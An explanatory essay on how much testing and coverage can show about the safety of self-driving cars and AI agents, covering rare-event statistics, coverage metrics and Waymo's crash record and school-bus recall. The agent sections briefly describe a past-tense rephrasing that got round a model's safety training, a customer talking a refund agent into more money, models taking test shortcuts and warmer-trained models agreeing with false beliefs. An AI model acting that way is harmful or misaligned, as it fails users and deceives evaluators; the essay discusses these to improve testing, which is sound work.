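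Carmakers may not know how often even a known scenario will occur. Simulation and test tracks can show how a car behaves behind an icy truck, but not how often it will meet one. Putze doesn't count ordinary traffic data as a source for how often triggering conditions occur either.

### Driving until something turns up

The most direct evidence about unknown scenarios comes from driving long distances on representative roads and counting every failure, whether or not anybody foresaw it. The developer doesn't need a list of scenarios, and the zero-failure bound covers known and unknown ones together. The difficulty is how many miles this takes. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the mileage and found that all of them had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road tests.

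A draft of a newer document, ISO/TS 5083, covers cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. It suggests about as much road testing for them as for current driver-assistance systems, which a human supervises constantly. That amount seems to be based more on cost than on statistics.

### Simulation that searches for failures

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source traffic simulator designed to uncover "unknown unsafe events". The simulator starts with ordinary traffic modelled on recordings of human driving, in which drivers, cyclists and pedestrians react to the car under test. The researchers then add "adversities", such as a pedestrian who runs across against a red light. Each adversity has a rule for when it can happen, a dangerous behaviour, and a probability. For example, a driver might fail to brake for a vehicle less than 20 metres ahead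 that is moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly.

At realistic frequencies, these events would be almost as rare in simulation as on the road. A machine-learning method therefore makes them more common, depending on the traffic around the car, and the crash-rate estimate corrects for the change. In the simplest case, if an event happens 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues say this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

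Researchers used the simulator to test Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in a virtual copy of the Mcity test site in Michigan. In one run, another car cut in sharply and the Autoware car braked to a complete stop. When the road cleared, it moved off so cautiously that the car behind ran into it. Engineers could easily have listed a cut-in and a rear-end collision as separate tests, but they would have been less likely to test this sequence, in which the Autoware car's cautious restart led from one to the other.

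In a larger test of about 6,000 episodes, Autoware's planning software crashed about once every 240 miles. Sun and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about once every 540,000 miles. The result depends on how realistic the simulated road users are, but modest errors in the simulation probably can't explain a gap of about 2,000 times. However, the researchers gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test left out every failure to see or recognise something. Such failures are a large part of what ISO 21448 covers.

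TeraSim can also combine only the hazards that its users have programmed, so it will not simulate ice sliding off a truck unless somebody has thought of that. Koopman (2018) objected in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that simulation tests only what the developers have thought of. TeraSim partly addresses this objection by finding unforeseen combinations of foreseen events, but a search that finds nothing gives no upper bound on the risk from hazards outside the simulator.

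### Estimating how much remains unseen

Developers can also look at how often new types of situation still turn up. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is of an unseen type is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

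Suppose a test fleet has recorded 100,000 situations, and 40 types appear exactly once. The chance that the next situation is of an unseen type is then about 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%. This is because if one situation were removed from the record at random, there would be a 0.04% chance that no other situation in the record was of its type. The next situation on the road should be new about as often.

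This is a best estimate, not an upper limit. A standard upper bound at 95% confidence adds (1 + √2) × √(ln 80 / n), where n is the number of observations. That gives about 1.6%, about 40 times the estimate. The added term depends only on n, so the bound is very loose when new types are rare. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that adapts to the data and was tighter in the paper's experiments. It also stays valid if the developer checks it after every test and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

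Most unseen situations may be harmless, so a developer still has to estimate how often they lead to crashes. Suppose the fleet records one situation per mile. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. To keep crashes from unseen types of situation alone below that rate, the car must crash in fewer than about one in 210 of these situations if the 0.04% estimate is right, or one in 8,600 if the true figure is 1.6%. A developer could test this by keeping some types of situation out of development and trying the car on them later. But the types that engineers know well enough to hold back may be easier than those nobody has imagined.

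The estimate also doesn't account for severity. A plastic bag on the road and a car coming the wrong way down a motorway each count as one new type. Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose weighting each type by its consequences, but somebody would have to guess the weight of a type that nobody has seen.

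The choice of categories matters at least as much. The next situation can never count as new if an analyst files everything under "driving", but the estimate is 100% if each of the 100,000 situations gets its own category, because every type then appears only once. Pal and colleagues showed this with 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting them by activity gave 14 types, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of use in thinly covered types rose as the categories became finer. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into types with fewer than five recordings.

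A carmaker that wants a low figure thus has a reason to use broad categories, and measures of test coverage have the same weakness. Li and colleagues define a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. This definition is more useful because it ties the categories to safety, although someone has to judge what each fix would prevent.

Finally, the estimate assumes that the next situation comes from the same mix as the recorded ones. A new city or a new kind of scooter changes the mix. The method from Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between testing and real use only if the developer knows what the difference is.

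### Koopman's heavy-tail objection

Developers reduce the risk from unseen hazards by driving, finding failures and fixing them, since even a perfect estimate of the risk doesn't reduce it. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that driving and fixing might never make a car safe enough, because the distribution of hazards may have a heavy tail, in which very many hazards, each extremely rare, together make up much of the risk.

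Koopman illustrated this with two cases, both with one dangerous surprise per million miles on average. A billion miles of testing would therefore produce about 1,000 surprises in either case:

| | Few hazards | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
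| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

Testing and fixing can remove almost all of the danger when there are few hazards, but when the danger is spread across very many rare hazards, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make the car only 1% better.

Good-Turing estimation can distinguish the two cases. In the heavy-tailed case, nearly every one of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of its kind, so about 99% of future surprises should be of a new kind. In the other case, almost none would be. Li and colleagues found a fairly long tail in 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at about 15% and was still not far below 10% after roughly 3,000 sessions. They sorted the failures into 538 categories, though, and broader categories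 would have made the tail look shorter.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the objection to ISO 21448. The standard assumes that developers can find and fix enough scenarios before release to make the risk acceptable, which may be impossible if the tail is heavy. They prefer UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that allows for more uncertainty at release and requires companies to track safety indicators and learn from experience on the road. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring, but as a follow-up after releasing a car that is already supposed to be safe enough.

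More recently, Koopman stressed in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things can combine in new ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Adding more pictures of people, poles and signs to the training data would not necessarily teach the car the difference.

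### How strong is the objection?

Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and the 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Whether driverless cars face such a tail depends partly on how well their software handles unfamiliar situations. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a case can be rare and absent from development but still easy. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane doesn't need separate training for sofas, ladders and sheets of ice. So even if situations have a heavy tail, failures may not. But learned software can also fail on ordinary things. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

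Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, treat the long-tail problem as one of rarity, since dangerous events happen so seldom that ordinary driving reveals little about them. Liu is also one of TeraSim's developers, and making dangerous events more common in simulation is a natural response to this problem. It should help with rare hazards that the simulator can produce, including many new combinations, but not with those it can't.

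A heavy tail also makes repair harder, more than it does measurement. In Koopman's example, a billion miles of driving measures the rate of surprises equally well in both cases. If one surprise per million miles were acceptable, a company could release the car with nearly all of its 100,000 hazards unidentified. Koopman agrees that the aim is to catch enough hazards, not all of them, but expects this to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all. A company that relies on the measured rate also has to drive the full test distance, and the result applies only while the roads and the software stay much the same.

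The most practical reply is that a car doesn't have to be able to interpret every surprise if it can detect that something is wrong and respond safely. A separate safety subsystem, like the one Zhao and colleagues suggest, can override unsafe commands, though it may depend on the same faulty perception as the main driving system. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants whom the car can contact for help, which Koopman takes as an admission that the software cannot handle rare situations alone.

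This arrangement brings a human back into some decisions, but usually only when the car requests help. It may fail to do so because machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. When it does request help, the assistant needs enough information and time to respond, and may still get it wrong. Stopping to wait is not always safe, and Koopman and Widen describe stranded robotaxis that got in the way of emergency crews. The developer no longer has to show that the car can handle every unforeseen situation, but must show that it will detect one. The tests for that also consist of situations somebody has thought of.

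## What does a coverage figure measure?

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests included, so calculating it requires a count of all the relevant situations. A million test miles is not a coverage figure, because there is no total number of miles to divide it by. The number of failures found isn't one either, since nobody knows how many failures exist. The count of relevant situations comes from a list that somebody drew up, and a different list can change the coverage figure even if the tests stay the same.

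ISO 21448 asks for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", which according to Betschinske and colleagues includes unknown scenarios. Nobody can calculate a percentage of unknown scenarios, so carmakers count other things:

| What they count | Denominator | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of the operational design domain | Every combination of the listed conditions, such as rain at night on a motorway | At least one test in each combination |
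| Scenario types | A catalogue of types, such as cut-ins and merges | At least one test of each type |
| Parameter ranges | The speeds, gaps and angles possible within one type, divided into steps | At least one test at each step |
| Recorded driving | Every moment in a set of recordings | Every moment belongs to some type in the catalogue |
| Risk-weighted slices | A list of dangerous conditions, weighted by how much each matters | Enough examples of each condition |

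Each of these coverage figures leaves some cases out. A carmaker that tests how its software responds when another car cuts in 10, 15 and 20 metres ahead has covered every distance on its list, but the software might still fail at 12 metres.

### Ten conditions, ten million combinations

Suppose an operational design domain has ten conditions, such as weather, lighting and road type, and each can take five values. That gives 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. A large computing cluster could run that many short simulations, but five more conditions would raise the number to about 30 billion.

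Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values instead, a method called combinatorial testing. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed, and a few dozen are usually enough in practice. For triples, there are 15,000 combinations and each test covers 120, so at least 125 tests are needed. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a small example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Of the 36 combinations, 34 are valid, and nine tests cover every valid pair.

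Testing combinations of a few values works well if most faults depend on only a few conditions, and in conventional software they seem to. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures. Two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST, the US standards institute, calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

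But a suite that covers all pairs can easily miss a fault that needs four conditions at once. Suppose a car fails to detect a lorry only when the lorry is white, it is raining, it is dusk, and the road curves. Those four conditions have 625 combinations of values, and a suite of 40 tests can include at most 40 of them, so it has about a 6% chance of including the dangerous one. For this reason, testers usually add random tests, according to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019).

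It's also less clear that most failures in machine-learning software involve only a few conditions. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, assumes this as part of its method. A neural network that processes camera images may fail because of a texture or shape that doesn't correspond to any condition on the list.

Even full coverage of the list gives little information about how often the car fails. One success in a cell rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, and the 3/n bound applies to each cell separately.

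### How much driving does the catalogue explain?

Developers can also check a catalogue against real driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed four coverage measures in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* and tried them on drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. Their catalogue had ten scenario types, such as following a car that slows down or being overtaken.

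One measure is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one type, which was about 75%. In the other 25%, no vehicle near the car fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding an eleventh type, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study), would raise the figure to 100%. That addition is reasonable, but it shows how easily the figure can rise without new data or tests. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a catalogue with only two types, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also reach 100%.

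Another measure checks whether the recordings contain enough variety within each type. Analysts attach tags to each scenario, such as "truck" or "vehicle at left", and count the examples of every pairing of a tag with a type:

Coverage = Σ min(n, examples of the pairing) / (n × number of pairings)

Here n is the number of examples wanted for each pairing, and the minimum stops thousands of examples of common pairings from making up for a missing pairing. With n = 10, coverage was 100%. But the 18 tags described only the kind, position and movement of nearby vehicles. Rain, darkness and pedestrians were not on the list, so their absence from the recordings could not lower the figure.

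The remaining two measures are whether the catalogue accounts for each nearby vehicle, and for how long. Coverage was complete for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but fell when the analysts included neighbouring lanes. This is more informative than the 75% because it shows a specific gap in the catalogue, that vehicles two lanes away have no main role in any of the ten types.

The size of the catalogue also affects how much data a developer needs. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a machine-learning model to sort about 14,000 scenarios from the same motorway recordings into categories. They added an imaginary category that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, then simulated how many scenarios a developer would have to record to be 95% sure of seeing every category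 at least once. By the 3/n rule, the imaginary category alone requires about 3,000. The simulation required 3,853 scenarios with 64 real categories but 35,773 with 253, because a finer division creates more rare categories. The 14,000 scenarios are therefore more than enough for the coarse catalogue but less than half of what the fine one needs. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

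### SCOUT and RISC

A human annotator takes 10 to 15 minutes to sort each recorded scene before it can be counted. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method from Stanford and the robotaxi developer Nuro. The denominator of the coverage figure is 68 types of traffic conflict, such as turning across another car's path, from a large study of American drivers.

The researchers used 8,000 labelled scenes to train a large image-and-text model to recognise these conflicts. That model labelled 80,000 more scenes, which the researchers used to train a much smaller model, SCOUT, to predict the labels. SCOUT uses data that the car's software has already computed, so it doesn't need to process the video again. On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share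 of true conflicts it finds. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model. The reference labels came mostly from an automated tool that experts designed, so the scores measure agreement with that tool more than with human judgement.

On average, about 18% of the conflicts that SCOUT reports are wrong. These errors hardly matter for a common type with thousands of examples, but a few false labels could make a rare type look covered when the fleet has never encountered it. The list also comes from human driving, and a robotaxi that stops in the road and blocks an ambulance may not count as being in a conflict under the study's definition. SCOUT records which conflicts a car has encountered but doesn't measure how well the car handled them.

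Another weakness is that every type counts equally, though some gaps are much more dangerous than others. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes weighting conditions by risk. A language model suggests dangerous conditions, called slices, and engineers review them. Each slice's weight depends on the harm a missed hazard could cause, how often the condition occurs, how hard the hazard is to detect, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. The method then picks the images with the highest total weight for close examination.

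Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from a car's front camera, with a limit of 200 images to examine. Of the images the method picked, 98.5% were in a risk slice and contained at least one pedestrian that the detection software had missed, compared with 34.0% of randomly selected images.

Most of that gain comes from how the score works. Only 366 of the 1,000 images were in any risk slice, so a random selection could score only about 37% on average, however bad the software was. The software missed more than 95% of the pedestrians in the random selection, so 200 images picked at random from the 366 would probably have scored above 90%. The experiment shows that the slices contain many failures, but it provides little evidence about whether the weights help to find them.

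RISC's reporting rule is more useful because it requires the developer to state, alongside each result, which slices have too little evidence. Night had the second-highest weight in the experiment, but only two of the 1,000 images showed it, and only three showed glare. An average over all 1,000 images would have hidden these gaps.

### Does a high figure justify release?

Supporters of structured coverage want evidence that outsiders can check. A regulator can do little with a mileage total, but can look through a catalogue of test scenarios and ask why none include snow. De Gelder and colleagues present their measures as part of the argument a carmaker makes when it applies for approval, and Yildiz and colleagues expect regulators to demand systematic validation. Measuring coverage also saves effort, because testers can pick a type of scenario they haven't tested instead of running another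 ordinary cut-in.

Critics reply that the figure measures coverage of the catalogue, but people will read it as coverage of what happens on the road. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on how to find dangerous scenarios and knew of no method that completely defines an operational design domain. If the domain's boundary is vague, a company can explain away a failure by saying the situation lay outside it. De Gelder and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They distinguish the conditions a car is designed for from those it will meet, and leave it to future research to measure how fully the design conditions cover the real ones.

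The critics are right that a high coverage figure isn't enough to justify releasing a car. A developer that has covered 990 of 1,000 cells can report 99%, but the other ten could contain most of the danger, and hazards missing from the list don't lower the figure. Coverage is much more useful for finding gaps. A low figure on a sensible list is a good reason to delay release, and the empty cells show what to test next. A developer should therefore publish the list along with the percentage.

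### What would the denominator be for an agent?

Carmakers can at least start from roads, weather and traffic, which change slowly and obey physics. An AI agent receives instructions in ordinary language and reads files and web pages that may contain anything. Its actions are also hard to list. An agent with 20 tools that makes ten calls can call them in 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) different sequences. Testers can easily cover all 400 ordered pairs of tools, but the danger often lies in what the agent does with a tool, since a command-line tool can either list the files in a folder or delete them.

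Language inputs are also difficult to divide into cells, because requests with the same meaning can produce different results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. A test suite could cover the category "requests for dangerous instructions" with a thousand present-tense examples and still miss this failure.

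One alternative is to count the rules an agent has to follow. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes an "operational envelope", similar to a car's operational design domain, for agents in regulated industries. The envelope specifies the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how much the agent may do without approval. For example, an agent that checks for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

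Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its rules. If the agent passes at least 95% of them, it receives a signed certificate that approves it for use. If it passes between 80% and 95%, a human has to approve its deployment, and below 80% the system blocks it. The certificate applies to one version of the agent, the underlying model and the rules, so a change to any of them requires a new certificate. The tests should also cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations.

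In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, the tests fell far short of that. Tuan and Sanyal checked them against 125 requirements from American and Vietnamese law. Scenarios generated from the structured rules covered 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for a common method that invents different kinds of user. A simple prompt that named only the agent's role and industry reached 41%, which was not statistically significantly different from 48.3%.

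Scenarios with higher coverage didn't catch more faults either. The researchers planted 25 faults in the agents, such as a wrong reporting threshold. The scenarios with the highest coverage caught 40% of the faults, while those from the other methods caught between 48% and 57%. These differences may be due to chance. When two other models wrote scenarios from the structured rules, the tests caught 51% and 56%. But the pilot gives no reason to think that covering more rules helps tests catch faults, whereas covering more value combinations did help in the conventional software that Qin and colleagues studied.

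Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and the same author designed both the structured rules and the checklist for measuring coverage. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge this, and also that a regulation missing from the rules becomes a blind spot. The approval threshold is also very lenient as a limit on failures, since an agent that fails one scenario in 20 can pass. They call the thresholds illustrative and say that no agent in the pilot reached 95%.

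A test can cover a rule and still miss a failure to apply it. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that checked new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test with an unaccented name would have covered the sanctions rule without revealing the fault. A list of regulations is unlikely to include such differences in spelling.

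### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. They give three main reasons. Many tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can find shortcuts to the right answer. Good scores also don't reliably predict behaviour with real users. And general-purpose models have so many uses that testers cannot anticipate every way the models might fail.

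A test suite can cover everything on its list and still miss errors that the list leaves out. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The original and warmer models took the same tests, so any coverage figure for those tests would be identical. If the developer has samples of real use, testing on them could reveal such a difference.

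### Which agents are narrow enough?

Coverage can be very informative for an agent with few possible inputs and actions. For example, an agent might decide on refunds from a fixed form with five reasons for the refund, four kinds of product, three payment methods, four price bands and two countries, which makes 480 combinations. The developer could test each combination 3,000 times with different names, dates and amounts. That is 1.44 million tests, which is feasible for software. If none failed, the developer could be 95% confident that any given combination, taken separately, had a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, provided the tests were independent and resembled real forms.

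If the form includes a comment box, the inputs are open-ended again, and a customer can use the box to try to talk the agent into a larger refund. The developer can reduce the comments' influence by keeping them away from the part that makes the decision, and by having ordinary software reject any refund above a limit. As long as that software works, the limit holds whatever the customer writes, even if the developer never tested that kind of comment.

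Agents that check compliance or answer customers are less narrow. A developer may be able to list their rules and permitted actions, and can then reasonably report how many of them the tests exercised. But the developer can't list every document and message the agents will read, and the case of the Vietnamese names shows that these inputs can cause failures. A report that tests covered 95% of the rules is useful evidence that the developer hasn't forgotten a rule, but weak evidence that the agent will follow the rules.

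A coverage percentage cannot support a claim about the safety of a general coding or browsing agent, because the agent can run almost any program or open almost any page, and an attacker can choose the words it reads. Its developer can still list the tools, tasks and attacks it tested so that others can look for omissions. A bank that lets such an agent read only one folder and gives it no internet access has far fewer situations to test.

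## What did the road show that tests before release had missed?

Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, after years of testing with people at the wheel. Its cars have since covered hundreds of millions of miles without human drivers, enough to compare its tests before release with what happened afterwards.

### What Waymo examined before removing the driver

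Much of the early evidence came from supervised driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, only about 65,000 of them without a trained operator at the wheel. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what would have happened if the operator had not. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation, so most of the count depended on the simulation being accurate.

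6.1 million miles was much too short a distance to support a claim about deaths. Even with no deaths, it shows only that the death rate is below about 49 per 100 million miles, a limit about 45 times the human rate.

Waymo therefore also tested its software on serious crashes involving human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, a city near Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Other tests compared the software with a mathematical model of a sober human driver who always watches the road. Waymo (2023) cited both kinds of study, alongside its first million miles without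 a driver, as evidence that its cars reduce injuries and deaths.

Tests on reconstructed crashes are good evidence that software avoids the mistakes that cause people to crash, such as speeding or looking at a phone. They can't reveal crashes that only software would cause, because the reconstructions are all of crashes that human drivers had.

Waymo's paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) combines evidence like this with hazard analysis and monitoring of cars in service. Waymo judges its software against several criteria rather than a single crash rate, and has to decide that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Outsiders can't repeat that judgement, because Waymo publishes its methods but not its full results.

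### The record since release

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. In that comparison, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026 and cover about 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

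Other organisations have checked parts of this record. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, compares about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. Insurance claims are another check, since they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found only two injury claims against Waymo.

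| Comparison with human drivers | Miles without a driver | What it counts | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Crashes serious enough to report to the police | 68% fewer |
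| Insurance study cited by Jang | 25.3 million | Injury claims by other people | 92% fewer |

The 95% figure comes from a small number of crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58. If the human figure is right, a count of three is compatible with a true reduction between about 85% and 99%, and even 85% would be a very large improvement.

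The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish than Waymo's. People leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo must tell the federal government about contacts far too small for a police report. Researchers therefore either leave out Waymo's smallest crashes or raise the human rate to allow for unreported ones. Jang lists further corrections for the type of vehicle and road. Each correction is an estimate that could be wrong in Waymo's favour, though counts of serious injuries and airbag deployments depend less on what people choose to report. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which makes its driving look worse than it is.

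IIHS found large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there. Human drivers had 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles across the four cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. At that rate, they would have had about two crashes over the Austin distance, so the Austin sample is too small to show much about how Waymo compares with human drivers there.

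Driverless cars' injury figures look better partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from several driverless-car companies, with Waymo's making up most of them. About half the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes, but its reduction in injuries would probably look smaller if researchers measured it per passenger trip.

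### Is that enough driving for a claim about deaths?

RAND estimated that driverless cars would have to travel at least 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the motorcyclist.

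There is no sign in either crash that Waymo's software drove badly, but both deaths belong in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. Two deaths in 271 million miles is about 0.7 per 100 million, below RAND's national rate of 1.09 for human drivers. This is encouraging, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.3, so the record doesn't show that the cars cause fewer deaths. The national rate also covers rural roads and motorways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

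The miles also come from many versions of the software, and each update makes the older miles weaker evidence about the current one. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four older cities. At that pace, a single version would take about a year and a half to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo updates its software much more often.

Nearly all of this driving came after Waymo decided to carry the public without a driver. Judged by crashes, the decision now looks right, but the evidence available in 2020 could not have shown that.

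### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. It noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

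Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and made it drive on.

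Waymo had foreseen the situation but tested it poorly. The cars recognised school buses well enough to slow or stop for them, and the feature behind the mistake had caused no such trouble before August. A test that ended when the car stopped would have passed, and a coverage report could have listed "stopped school bus" as tested. To find the fault, testers would have had to run the new release in traffic that triggered the wrong prediction and continue the test until the bus pulled in its stop sign.

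On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. After what the filing calls "successful validation", it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at certain times, but Waymo declined because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then the district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November, according to School Bus Fleet. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after its safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

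Violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, who was supposed to catch mistakes, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, adds that five human drivers passed the same bus.

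On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to the agency's filing, cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

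The fix may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the fixed software has been on the road for much longer and in a growing fleet. If the cars drove five times as far after the fix as before it, most violations would still come after the fix even if it cut the rate by two-thirds. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because police don't see every violation and schools close for the summer.

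NHTSA and Waymo could settle much of this by publishing the number of violations per encounter. In January, Waymo's safety chief said its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). At 3,000 a week, one week without a violation would support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, and ten such weeks would support fewer than one in 10,000, if somebody checked every encounter. For now, it's fair to say that Waymo wrongly believed it had solved the whole problem. The November update may still have fixed the fault it was meant to fix but left others, including mistakes by remote assistants.

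### Closed freeway lanes

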